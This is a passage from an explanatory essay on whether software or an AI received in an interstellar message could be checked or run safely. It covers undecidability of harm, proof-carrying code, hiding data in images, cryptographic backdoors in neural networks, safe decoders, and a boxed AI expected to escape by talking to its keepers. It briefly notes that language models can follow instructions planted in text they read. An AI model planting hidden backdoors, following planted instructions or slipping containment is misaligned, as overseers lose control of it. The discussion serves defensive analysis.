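Carrigan assumed a link of 100,000 bits a second. Leech rejected most of what Carrigan wrote about computers but called this part of the work "beyond reproach". A calculation in The Space Review gives a similar rate for a powerful transmitter. Over ten light years, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, with its 100-watt transmitter and two-metre dish, could send only about 200 bits a year. A transmitter of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, with a 70-metre dish could send data about ten billion times faster, at some 60,000 bits a second.

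Lemarchand is less optimistic about radio. He puts the limit at a few thousand bits a second because radio waves scintillate, or flicker, as they pass through the gas between the stars. He thinks lasers could carry far more. The table gives times for both rates, using 3,000 bits a second for the slower one.

| Content | Size | At 100,000 bits a second | At 3,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicOS, at two bits a symbol | 76 kilobytes | 6 seconds | 3 minutes |
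| Human genome, as Carrigan estimated its information content | 0.05 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 37 hours |
| Operating system | 1 gigabyte | 22 hours | 31 days |
| Small language model | 4 gigabytes | 3.7 days | 4 months |
| Large AI model | 1 terabyte | 2.5 years | 85 years |
| Carrigan's "ultimate" message | 25 exabytes | 63 million years | 2.1 billion years |

Each figure is the size in bits divided by the rate. The genome, for instance, is 400 million bits, which take 4,000 seconds at the faster rate. These are times for one uninterrupted pass, without error-correcting code. A single telescope would need longer, because the source sets every day.

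People already use AI models of the two sizes in the table. Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the numbers set during training. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. A model with eight billion parameters, at half a byte each, fits into four gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. An embedded AI like those people now build could therefore arrive in days or years at Carrigan's rate. The larger one would take a lifetime at the slower rate, which might discourage the receivers.

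Turchin thinks much less data would be enough. In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, he borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI", the smallest program that can learn and improve itself without limit while keeping its original goal. He suggests that it might occupy hundreds of kilobytes, which would take no more than 80 seconds to send at Carrigan's rate. For comparison, he estimates that a human baby's brain depends on no more than 15 megabytes of genes.

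The comparison leaves out that genes can build a brain only inside a living cell and, in our case, a mother, and that the brain then needs years of experience. Similarly, the code that trains a language model today can be very short, but training a large one takes an enormous quantity of text and months of work by thousands of processors. A smaller seed would take less time to transmit, but the receivers would have to supply more data and computing power. Still, nobody knows how small a seed could be, and McConnell notes that an older civilisation might have found far more efficient methods than ours.

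Speed is another obstacle, and Turchin dismisses it too readily. He says that modern computers could imitate the sender's simple machine at trillions of operations a second, fast enough to run even the most complex program quite quickly. But a language model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word. If each of these took 1,000 NAND steps, an interpreter that performs a billion steps a second would produce one word about every four and a half hours. At a trillion steps a second, each word would take 16 seconds. A machine with a tape would be slower still, because it has to move along the tape to reach each number. Turchin does allow for a first program that sets up a faster machine. Without such a program, receivers who wanted more speed would have to recognise the multiplications and pass them to their own hardware, which would take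 effort and some understanding of the code.

### What the receivers have to do

Receivers may never understand a message well enough to build an interpreter for it. In reply to Turchin, Weird Things' *how not to download a sinister alien a.i* argues that people can read binary data only because they have agreed on dozens of standards, which alien senders wouldn't know, so even a simple hello might take years to decipher. Weird Things' *the trouble with an alien-human dictionary* (2011) raises the same doubt about messages like CosmicOS, because even simple binary signals assume a good deal about how strangers think of information and computers.

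A message that begins with counting largely answers the first complaint, because the sender supplies the standards along with the data. The receivers of the toy message still have to work out where one symbol ends and the next begins, and to assume that the statements are true examples rather than, say, questions or a list of common mistakes. The essay *Would aliens understand lambda calculus*, named after a notation for functions that underlies some programming languages, treats even the idea of giving a subject "foundations" as a product of human culture. If that is right, aliens might explain their machines in a way that no human would think of. A sender that wants its program to run would presumably choose the plainest explanation, but it might still choose badly.

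If the receivers failed to get an interpreter working, the result would be disappointing but fairly safe, because the program could not run. Partial success is more worrying, because once the interpreter works, the receivers can run a program without understanding it, just as people view compressed photographs without knowing how the compression works. A professional programmer who commented on McConnell's essay doubted that anyone could cope with alien software, given how often he had struggled with his colleagues' code. Another reader replied that specialists regularly work out what hostile software does even when its makers have tried to hide it. Both were talking about understanding a program, which is much harder than running one.

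Because nothing happens until somebody runs the program, the receivers can also stop at any point, whether before writing the interpreter, loading the program, or giving it any information about the Earth. Weird Things asks who would spend billions on a machine because aliens told them to. But writing an interpreter and running a small program on it would cost almost nothing, so the expense would deter only people who insisted on building the hardware. Turchin expects that if enough people had the message, someone would run it out of curiosity.

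Weird Things adds that engineers would notice if the plans became ominously vague or contradicted the stated purpose. That may well be true of a machine they assemble part by part, but they could run a program with a terabyte of parameters before anyone understood any of them.

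## Can a test decide in advance whether a received program is harmful?

Receivers with a working interpreter could examine the program before running it. A proof from the 1930s, which Hippke and Learned could have cited, shows that no test can judge every program correctly. This limit is weaker than the claim in their paper's title, "Message decontamination is impossible".

### Why no test works for every program

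Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which is which. For example, a program of a dozen lines could search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, and erase the disk if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that there are no such numbers, in which case the program searches forever and the disk is safe. Andrew Wiles didn't prove this until 1994, so for some 350 years nobody could have certified that the program was harmless.

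The general argument has six steps.

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect test for harm. It accepts any program and, after a finite time, returns either "harmful" or "safe", and it is always right.
2. Take any program P, and run it in an interpreter that gives it memory to work in and access to nothing else. P can then do no harm by itself.
3. Write a new program, Q, which runs P in this way and then erases the disk. Any other act that everyone agrees is harmful would do as well.
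4. If P stops, Q goes on to erase the disk. If P never stops, Q never gets that far. So Q is harmful exactly when P stops.
5. Give Q to the test. "Harmful" means that P stops, and "safe" means that it runs forever. A perfect test for harm would therefore also reveal, for every program, whether it ever stops.
6. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, and the logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. So there is no perfect test for harm.

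Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) to claim that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will stay contained.

The argument does not depend on what the harmful act is, which suggests that the same problem arises for properties other than harm. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that it arises for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "prints the number 7 at some point". According to Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

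Rice showed that accepting only programs that are sure to finish does not solve the problem. Even if a program finishes on every input, its users can try only some of the inputs, and a property such as harmfulness may depend on all of them.

The theorem does not apply to how a program is written, so anyone can check whether a file is longer than a megabyte or contains a certain sequence of bytes. Antivirus software has long searched files for byte sequences found in known viruses. But this method works only for viruses that somebody has already studied, and nobody will have studied a program from space.

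### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied the same kind of reasoning to virus detection. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a procedure D always recognises a virus. Cohen described a program that runs D on itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies it as not a virus, it infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can always recognise a virus.

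Cohen also concluded that precise removal generally depends on precise detection, because people who cannot tell which files are infected don't know which to remove. They can still get rid of a virus by removing more than they need to. Cohen's example is to delete every file written after a certain date, which removes any virus that arrived later but also everyone's work since then.

Cohen's program could not come from a distant sender, because it has to contain the test it defeats, and the sender cannot know which test people on Earth will use. But a sender could write the Fermat program without knowing anything about the test, as long as it knew that a certain mathematical question was hard. A sender with better mathematicians than ours could easily write programs whose behaviour we could not predict, whether or not it meant to.

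### What the proof leaves open

The halting argument shows that every test fails on some program, but that program may differ from test to test. People who receive a message have one particular program to judge, and the argument does not rule out a test that works on it. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

The method is often easy. The toy machine in the previous section always stops, and there are only 2⁷ = 128 ways to fill its seven cells at the start. Receivers could run a given program on all of them and learn everything it can do on this machine. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once, as Wiles's proof did for the Fermat program.

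A test can also avoid mistakes by returning "unknown" when it cannot decide. It might return "safe" for any program that has no jumps and touches only its own memory, "harmful" for any program that erases a simulated disk within a million steps, and "unknown" for everything else. Programmers can keep improving the test, but the halting argument shows that every error-free version will return "unknown" for some programs.

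Running the simulation for longer would still leave some programs in that category. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only six internal states that stops after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Someone who watched it for a lifetime would have good reason to think it would run forever.

A cautious receiver can leave alone any program the test labels "unknown" and trust those it labels "safe", but will also give up many harmless programs. Cohen noticed this tendency in computer security, where cautious rules make a system less and less useful until it is almost completely cut off. Evans (2017) is more optimistic in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, arguing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that researchers should aim for methods that work well in practice.

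Hippke and Learned would have to show that every complex message belongs in the "unknown" category, not just that the category exists, to prove that nobody can clear a complex message with certainty. The halting argument gives no reason to think that every complex message belongs there, and a program that only unpacks photographs may well be simple enough to clear.

### Real computers are finite

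Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has only finitely many possible states. If a program running without outside input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. So if it has not stopped after as many steps as there are states, it never will. Whether a program will stop, which Turing proved undecidable in general, is therefore decidable on a computer with finite memory.

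But there are too many states to examine. One kilobyte of memory contains 8,192 bits, so it can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. The larger AI model in the previous section would occupy a terabyte, a billion times as much memory.

In practice, the obstacle is the amount of work the test requires, and whether the question is undecidable in Turing's sense makes little difference. Engineers reduce the work by reasoning about many of a program's states together, much as one can show that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding every pair. This works well when the program has a clear structure and its author wanted other people to understand it.

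### A program that arrives with its own proof

A program's author usually knows why it is safe, so it makes sense to ask the author for the proof. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described a method by which a computer can "determine with certainty that it is safe to execute a program" from an untrusted source. Hippke and Learned use the same phrase in their abstract, where they deny that a complex message can be decontaminated "with certainty".

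The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, an exact set of rules about what a program may do. For example, a program may read only certain parts of the memory. The programmer sends a program together with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules. The owner's computer then works out from the program which statement needs proving, and checks that the proof establishes it. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program without further checks.

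Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, like checking a completed sudoku. The sender doesn't have to be honest, because if somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program also obeys the rules. Necula writes that the owner has to trust only the checking software and the soundness of the policy, but the owner has to trust the hardware too.

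This doesn't contradict Turing, because the method doesn't try to judge every program. It refuses any program without a valid proof, even a harmless one, so a refusal leaves open whether the program is harmful. Necula's examples were small. In one, the proof shows that a routine for adding up the numbers in a list reads only memory it is allowed to read. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already used the idea to protect the kernel, the core of an operating system.

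The arrangement is awkward between stars because a sender cannot read a policy that people on Earth publish today. But a considerate sender could guess much of what the receivers would want to know. Along with a program for unpacking photographs, it could send proofs that the program always stops and stays within stated limits on steps and memory cells. These proofs would apply to the imaginary computer defined in the message rather than to our own computers.

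The receivers would have to translate the proofs into a logic they trust, or use them as hints for proofs of their own. If they misunderstood the sender's reasoning, their proof would probably fail the check. A mistake in writing the policy would be more dangerous, because the checker would then enforce the wrong rules.

### What counts as harm?

Even a correct policy covers only what somebody has managed to define. A computer can check a proof that a program writes only to cells 1 to 1,000, because that rule is exact. "Does not harm people" is far less exact, since the consequences depend on who reads the output, what they believe and what they do next. A program could stop on time, stay inside its permitted memory and still print the blueprints for the nanobots in Hippke and Learned's example.

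Cohen's definition of a virus is exact, but it does not separate harmful programs from harmless ones. He describes a virus that asks the user's permission and saves disk space by compressing the programs it infects. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, also meets the definition when somebody uses it to compile a new version of itself.

The vagueness of "harm" is a bigger problem for a guarantee of safety than for the halting argument against one. The argument needs only one act that everyone regards as harmful, such as erasing a disk full of medical records, while a complete guarantee would have to cover every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

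Checking the program's output instead of the program does not remove the difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some settings no efficient filter can distinguish an AI's harmful output from harmless output.

### Could there be something else in the file?

So far, the receivers have known which part of the message is the program, but they might also worry about material they have not noticed.

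Compression removes regularities from data. In English, a *q* is nearly always followed by a *u*, so the *u* adds almost no information and an efficient code would use almost no space for it. If a sender removes every such regularity, the message looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code. Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended this idea to radio waves and light in *The Physical Limits of Communication* (2004). They showed that if a receiver doesn't know the format, the most efficient transmission for a given amount of energy looks like black-body radiation, the glow that any warm object gives off.

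The paper presents this as a thought experiment and doesn't show how anyone could build such a transmitter. If the receiver cannot measure the directions of the arriving photons, or if the sender broadcasts to unknown recipients, the ideal spectrum has a different shape, which is easy to tell from that of an ordinary black body. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017), an earlier paper in the same series as Hippke and Learned's, adds practical objections. Near a wavelength of one nanometre, for example, the signal would imitate a body at about three million degrees, hotter than the surface of any star.

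A sender who wants attention has to make at least part of the signal stand out from natural sources, as *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) points out. The result matters more after the discovery, when the receivers have a file and want to be sure they have found everything in it. Garrett warns that very high entropy, meaning that the data are very unpredictable, is a feature of compressed or encrypted data as well as random noise.

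A photograph can hold a lot of hidden data. The uncompressed picture of the Earth in McConnell's example takes up 27 megabytes. If each byte records the brightness of one colour at one point, changing its last bit alters that brightness by at most one step in 256, which nobody would see. Those last bits add up to about 3.4 megabytes, enough for more than 40 copies of CosmicOS. In a real photograph, camera noise often makes them look random anyway.

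Statistical tests cannot prove that a file is only noise, because they detect only certain patterns and the file may have others. The first million digits of pi pass the usual tests for randomness, although a very short program can produce them. Someone who recognises the digits can show that a simple rule generates them, but no general method can establish that a file has no such rule.

It is not even clear what it means for a file to contain something. Flipping each bit of a random-looking thousand-bit file wherever a second file has a 1 can produce any text of the same length, depending on the second file. As Cohen wrote more generally, "information only has meaning in its interpretation".

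Text hidden in the message's photographs will not harm people who never notice it. The danger is greater when the message also contains a program that can find the hidden data. Inspectors might examine that program by itself and find nothing wrong, because the harmful instructions are in the photographs. They would have to judge the program together with everything it can read. Alternatively, they could set the last bit of every byte in the photographs to zero, which would erase anything hidden in those bits without their having to detect it.

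### Backdoors in neural networks

If the program is an AI like those people now build, most of it will be a neural network. This is a long list of parameters, which a computer combines with the input in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The halting argument hardly matters for a single step of such a network, since the computer always finishes after a known number of operations. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Reading the parameters doesn't help much either, because they don't contain readable instructions such as "erase the disk".

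A network may also behave well on almost every input and badly on a few that its maker has chosen. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the network approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a backdoor and proved two main results about it.

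If secure digital signatures exist, a maker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an inspector who lacks the key, and can only try inputs and look at outputs, has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

An inspector who can also read all the parameters and the training data is in a better position, and the result for this case is much narrower. It covers two ways of training networks with a single hidden layer, the layer of calculations between input and output. For these, no efficient procedure can distinguish a network with the backdoor from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. For one of the two methods, these problems concern lattices, which are regular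 grids of points in many dimensions. Most cryptographers believe that such problems are this hard, but nobody has proved it.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a later extension to arbitrary networks and language models. It depends on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found a more natural construction for networks with many layers, under three conditions:

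- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers and makes it much shorter.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The maker of such a network knows a secret way to change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs that differ so much but give such similar outputs. Even unlimited computing power would give an inspector only a small advantage in telling this network from an honestly made one. Honestly made networks also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are, so the difference lies in what the maker knows and an inspector has almost nothing to find in the network itself.

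By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that if an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network through the labels on its training examples alone, a defender with full access to the network can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. The defender needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, but some must be examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the theorem does not cover the sender of an interstellar message, who can choose every parameter directly.

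None of these theorems exactly fits a network from space. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a suspicious network with what honest training would have produced. People on Earth would be in a worse position, because they would have no idea what an honest alien network looks like. On the other hand, the sender has to get the right input to the network after the receivers have started it. A distant sender cannot enter it directly, but the receivers might supply it by giving the network later parts of the transmission to translate.

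Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the network a little further may not work, because they could make backdoors based on digital signatures survive further training. Adding random noise to every input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret changes that trigger the backdoor are, and too much noise makes the network useless. The defender could also control the training, including the random numbers it starts from. For a message, this would mean asking the sender for training data instead of a finished network. The receivers could then choose the random numbers themselves, which would defeat the backdoors that depend on tampering with them. The data could still be harmful, however, and the receivers would have to pay for the training.

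## Which messages could be read without running any of their code?

Receivers do not have to judge whether a program is safe if they never run it. If they can extract text or pictures from a message with their own software, any program in it stays in storage as a string of bits. Hippke and Learned accept this for plain text and for images that are easy to print, but it also holds for much of what they call complex.

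### Pictures made of dots

On 16 November 1974, Frank Drake and the staff of the Arecibo Observatory sent 1,679 bits towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. *The Last Arecibo Message* (Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) describes the broadcast as a demonstration of human technology. The transmitter switched between two frequencies 10 hertz apart, one for 0 and one for 1.

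The message has 1,679 bits. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, receivers can arrange the bits as a rectangle in only two ways, apart from a single line. Rows of 23 show a human figure, the telescope's dish, the double helix of DNA, and some numbers and chemistry, while rows of 73 look like a jumble. If the message had been one bit longer, receivers would have had 38 widths to try, because 1,680 has many factors.

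A program that draws this picture reads one bit at a time, colours the next square black or white, and starts a new row after every 23 squares. It takes 1,679 steps, whatever the bits are. The bits determine the colours but not what the program does next, so they cannot make it do anything except draw a picture.

A reader can find the grid without understanding the picture. In 1962 Drake sent an early version to nine colleagues and got one answer, from the engineer Bernard Oliver, who sent back a string of bits that formed an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had evidently found the grid, but Heller (2017) writes in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that the content of Drake's picture was hardly interpretable even for an educated person.

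Heller ran a much larger test, the SETI Decrypt Challenge, which Hippke and Learned use as their example of a simple message. In April 2016 he posted its 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook and asked six questions about the imaginary senders, such as how tall they were. The number of bits is the product of three primes, 7, 359 and 757, so there are six possible row widths. In rows of 359, the bits form seven pages, each 757 rows high. The three factors could also have been the dimensions of a solid block. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023), which proposes a way to recover a message without knowing its format, recalls the scientists in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, who spend months or years trying to fit a three-dimensional object into two dimensions. Heller helped solvers with the layout by making the first page an empty frame showing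 the page size.

The second page counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four pages show pictures of a wave, an alien, its transmitter and its home. Each picture has two very large numbers above it, a length and a time. The wave's length is 1.6368 × 10³⁴ units. This represents the signal's own wavelength, which receivers can measure as 66.3 centimetres. The alien's length is 6.048 × 10³⁴ units, 3.695 times as much, so the alien is 2.45 metres tall. The times work the same way. The signal took 50 years to arrive, and the alien's time is 3.6 times the journey's, which gives a lifetime of 180 years.

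By the deadline in June, 71 people, some working in teams, had submitted 66 correct solutions. Two of the solvers were high-school students. These numbers somewhat overstate the solvers' success, because Heller gave out the three factors as a hint and somebody posted a spoiler online. He estimates that about half of the solutions were independent. The solvers were also human, mostly with degrees, and they knew from his questions what to look for.

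Their method matters more to the safety question than their success rate, because none of them ran a program that came from the message. They all used computers, and wrote short programs in ordinary languages such as Python to arrange the bits, although Heller says a text editor would have been enough.

### Typesetting without TeX

Hippke and Learned's first example of unavoidable code is TeX. It is Turing-complete because authors can define new commands, and a command can call itself and behave differently depending on a condition. Most formulas need none of this. The formula Hippke and Learned print contains only fractions, powers, brackets, a few letters and the signs for sums and products. Receivers could write a renderer that supports about a hundred such elements and rejects any file containing anything else. Such a renderer could not carry out arbitrary computations. Wikipedia uses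 a similar method for the formulas its editors type, accepting only commands on a list.

A message from strangers would probably have to define new signs as it goes along, as the toy message did with ★. Receivers can allow this if every definition uses only signs that have already appeared, because then no sign can refer to itself and writing out the definitions always ends. The output can still be very long. If each of 30 signs stands for two copies of the one before, the last stands for 2³⁰ copies of the original, which is more than a billion. The renderer therefore also needs a limit on the length of its output and must reject any file that exceeds it.

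### Unpacking compressed data

Hippke and Learned's other example is the algorithm that unpacks a compressed message. But anyone who understands the algorithm can write their own program for it instead of running the sender's. For example, when a phone opens a photograph, it unpacks the file with software it already has, and the file supplies only numbers.

Run-length encoding is one of the simplest compression methods. Pictures often contain long runs of one colour, so the sender transmits the length and colour of each run instead of the colour of every square. Suppose four bits give the length, from 0 to 15, and a fifth bit gives the colour, with 0 for white and 1 for black. The table shows how a decoder fills a row of 23 squares.

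| Bits received | Meaning | Squares filled so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 0 | 9 white | 9 |
| 0101 1 | 5 black | 14 |
| 1001 0 | 9 white | 23 |

The sender has used 15 bits for 23 squares. The decoder reads five bits at each step and never goes back, so it must stop when the file ends. Each step produces at most 15 squares, so the picture has at most three squares for each bit in the file.

A badly written decoder could still be dangerous. If a faulty or malicious file contains two runs of 15, they total 30 squares, and a decoder that doesn't check the length will write the last seven into whatever memory lies beyond the row. Leech assumed that his imaginary attacker could exploit this kind of flaw. A decoder can prevent it by comparing each run with the space left in the row and rejecting the file if the run doesn't fit.

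Better compression methods take more work to program, but most can still be decoded without running any code from the message. The usual method in ZIP files, for instance, saves space by referring back to earlier passages, and its decoding also always stops. Older versions of the RAR format are one exception. They allowed an archive to include small programs that the unpacking software would run, so Hippke and Learned's worry has a real precedent.

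Even if the unpacking procedure arrives as a program, as McConnell proposes, receivers can read it, work out the method and write their own version. This should be manageable for run-length encoding, which needs only a few instructions, but perhaps not for a method that relies on a neural network with millions of parameters.

### Why "only a picture" is not enough

In 2021, researchers at Google analysed an attack on iPhones that arrived as a file disguised as an animated image. The file used an old format for scanned pages, in which a decoder builds up the page by combining patches of dots with logical operations like the NANDs of the toy message. A flaw in the decoder allowed these operations to reach memory outside the picture. The attackers combined more than 70,000 of them to build a small computer, although the format has no feature for running programs. The attackers could study the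 phone's software, which a distant sender cannot do, but the case still shows that a picture format does not guarantee safety unless the decoder is sound.

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and other computer scientists traced many such flaws to programs that act on data before checking all of it. Their remedy, language-theoretic security, treats the set of acceptable files as a language with an exact grammar. The programmer keeps the grammar simple enough that a program can always tell whether a file obeys it. The program checks the whole file before doing anything else, and rejects any file with a violation instead of trying to repair it.

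For the compressed version of the Arecibo picture, the grammar could require five-bit groups, runs that add up to exactly 23 squares in every row, and exactly 73 rows. A checker needs to store only the number of squares counted in the current row and the number of completed rows. These two counts have fewer than 2,000 possible combinations, so an engineer could check them all.

Larger decoders need a mathematical proof that they always stop within a stated number of steps, write only to the memory set aside for the picture, and follow the grammar. The proof covers every file that could arrive, so nobody has to prove anything about the message itself. Turing's result doesn't prevent this, because the receivers can write a decoder for which these properties are easy to prove. Microsoft already uses software with proofs of this kind to check network traffic in its cloud service.

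A strict decoder is hard to use on data from a telescope, because noise will flip some bits and the decoder will reject a file for a single wrong bit. The receivers would first have to repair the damage using the sender's error-correcting code or by comparing several repetitions. They also can't write a grammar until they know the format, and finding it may take a long time.

### A Sign in Space

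Decoding the message in A Sign in Space took more than a year. The artist Daniela de Paulis composed it with a programmer and an astronomer, and a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it on 24 May 2023. Three observatories recorded it, though the SETI Institute (2024) counts four.

Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes the recording as a 4.8-gigabyte string of numbers in which the simulated message was mixed with the spacecraft's routine data. Participants knew when the transmission was due, which they would not know with a real message. They compared it with earlier transmissions, noticed an unusually large packet of data and spent about a week filtering it. The result was an 8.2-kilobyte image of five clusters of white dots on a black background. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2024) reports that 5,000 people were involved and that the work took ten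 days.

Participants called the image the Starmap and offered hundreds of interpretations, including Morse code, braille and origami. On 7 June 2024, Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer in the United States, and his daughter Keli submitted the solution. The message's header pointed to a rule for moving the dots.

1. Divide the image into blocks of two cells by two.
2. If a block contains exactly one dot, move the dot a quarter turn anticlockwise within the block.
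3. Shift the division by one cell across and one down, so that the new blocks straddle the old ones, and repeat.

After 6,625 rounds, the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids. Groups of one, six, seven and eight dots stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, which have those atomic numbers, as Ken Chaffin explained in a note that DePaulis (2024) published in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*. The diagrams were visible for one round, about a tenth of a second in his simulation.

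Someone could in principle have done this with pencil and paper. Following 625 dots through 6,625 rounds takes about 4.1 million decisions, or 48 days without sleep at one decision a second. So Hippke and Learned are right that even a small message can make a computer necessary in practice. But Ken Chaffin wrote his own simulator, and running it was the easy part. KVIA (2024) reported that the Chaffins told CNN they had spent thousands of hours on ideas and simulations.

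A decoder can create a pattern that wasn't in the message. Another participant, the software engineer Ivi Hasanaj, told Scientific American that a decoder should add nothing of its own and that every operation should come from instructions in the message. The Chaffins did well by that standard. They took the rule from the header and added little except the number of rounds, which takes 13 bits to write down. Even if they had tried a million other rules first, choosing the right one would add only about 20 bits. Five recognisable molecules contain far more order than those choices could add, so most of it must have come from the message. The Chaffins didn't establish what the molecules were meant to convey, and ESA still describes the interpretation as open.

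One could also call the Starmap a program and the rule the machine that runs it. Conway's Game of Life, a similar system of cells and rules, is Turing-complete. A commenter on *The Single Rotation rule*, a blog post about the clockwise version of the Chaffins' rule, asked whether that rule is Turing-complete too. The answer doesn't affect the safety of this exercise, because the simulator could only move dots around an image of fixed size, and Ken Chaffin could stop it whenever he liked.

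Many people would now give the message to an AI model to interpret, and one participant did ask ChatGPT to suggest a first-contact message as a starting point. Garrett considers machine learning effective at recognising how a signal is modulated, but his warning about fluent readings that reflect a model's training applies to any attempt at interpretation. He adds that quick partial results would increase the pressure to act on them. A language model can also follow instructions in a text it is meant only to read, though a distant sender would have to write them in a language the model knows. Training a model on the message might also give it hidden traits. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. A model that had been made to favour owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too, although the numbers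 had no visible connection with them. The trait passed only between models that shared a base model. An alien sender's model would presumably share no base with ours, so hidden traits should not pass in this way, but that is an inference from experiments with human-made models and nobody can test it on alien data.

### Destroying what nobody has noticed

A safe decoder may still leave hidden data in the pictures it produces. Receivers can remove some of it by re-encoding each picture, which means decoding it into brightness values, setting the original file aside and saving the values in a format of their own. This discards anything in the file that was not part of the picture, such as comments or surplus data after the end. Security companies offer a similar service for email attachments.

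Data hidden in the brightness values will survive unless the receivers also alter the picture, for example by shrinking it, adding noise, or printing it and photographing the print. In McConnell's picture of the Earth, they could erase the last three bits of every byte instead of only one, which would remove about ten megabytes where data could be hidden. The other 17 megabytes would remain, and a sender could hide data there in features coarse enough to survive, as people already do with watermarks designed to survive printing. Re-encoding reduces how much data a picture can hide, but the receivers cannot be certain that none is left.

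Re-encoding a message may also destroy it. Shrinking or blurring the Starmap as a precaution would probably have hidden the amino acids, because finding them depends on the exact position of the dots. Compressed data are just as easily damaged, and an altered program would usually stop working. It therefore makes sense to re-encode the copies that people look at and store the original, which can do nothing until somebody decodes it.

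### Where safe reading ends

Hippke and Learned make an exception for printable images, but printing two million dots in practice takes a computer, so the exception already relies on software and a printer that work properly. If receivers can trust a decoder with one photograph, they can trust it with a million in the same format. An archive too large to print may therefore be technically as safe as a single page.

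The receivers could read a message without running its code if they understood its format well enough to write down the rules and build a decoder with fixed limits. They could do this for text, sound, drawings, photographs and tables of numbers, and for compressed versions of these if they could work out the compression method. They could also display a program as text and study it. For McConnell's simulation of a solar system, they could read the starting positions and velocities as a table and calculate the orbits with their own software. Reading a message this way is about as safe as any computing on Earth, but it still depends on sound hardware and correct proofs, and it does not protect against a picture that turns out to be a blueprint for something harmful.

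An unpacking program that is too complicated to rewrite is a borderline case. If the receivers run it in their own interpreter, which gives it no information about the Earth, stops it after a set number of steps and can only display dots, the program will produce the same picture every time. The sender could have sent that picture directly in a longer message, so if the interpreter has no flaws, running the program is no more dangerous than viewing the picture.

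This reasoning fails for a program that is useful only because it responds to people, such as McConnell's proxies or the galactic library in Hippke and Learned's story. It has to receive questions to answer them, and it may choose its answers based on what the questions reveal. Receivers could safely print out its trillion parameters, but they would learn almost nothing from them and would have to run the program to get any answers.

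## Would it be safe to run the program on an isolated computer?

In Hippke and Learned's thought experiment, a small group within a government keeps the message private and runs the AI it contains on the sealed computer on the Moon, with the fusion bombs and any other safety devices the reader wants to add. Hippke and Learned still expect the AI to get out, because people have to talk to it.

Receivers can store a message and inspect its code without running it. The sender's instructions control a machine only when the program runs. Carrigan's proposal to analyse signals on isolated machines covers all of these steps, whereas the story about the Moon concerns only a program that is already running and communicating.

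Receivers who don't trust the computer's isolation could also store the message and leave the program unrun for a century while their methods of inspection improved. They would lose only the use of the program's answers in the meantime.

### Useful answers need a way out

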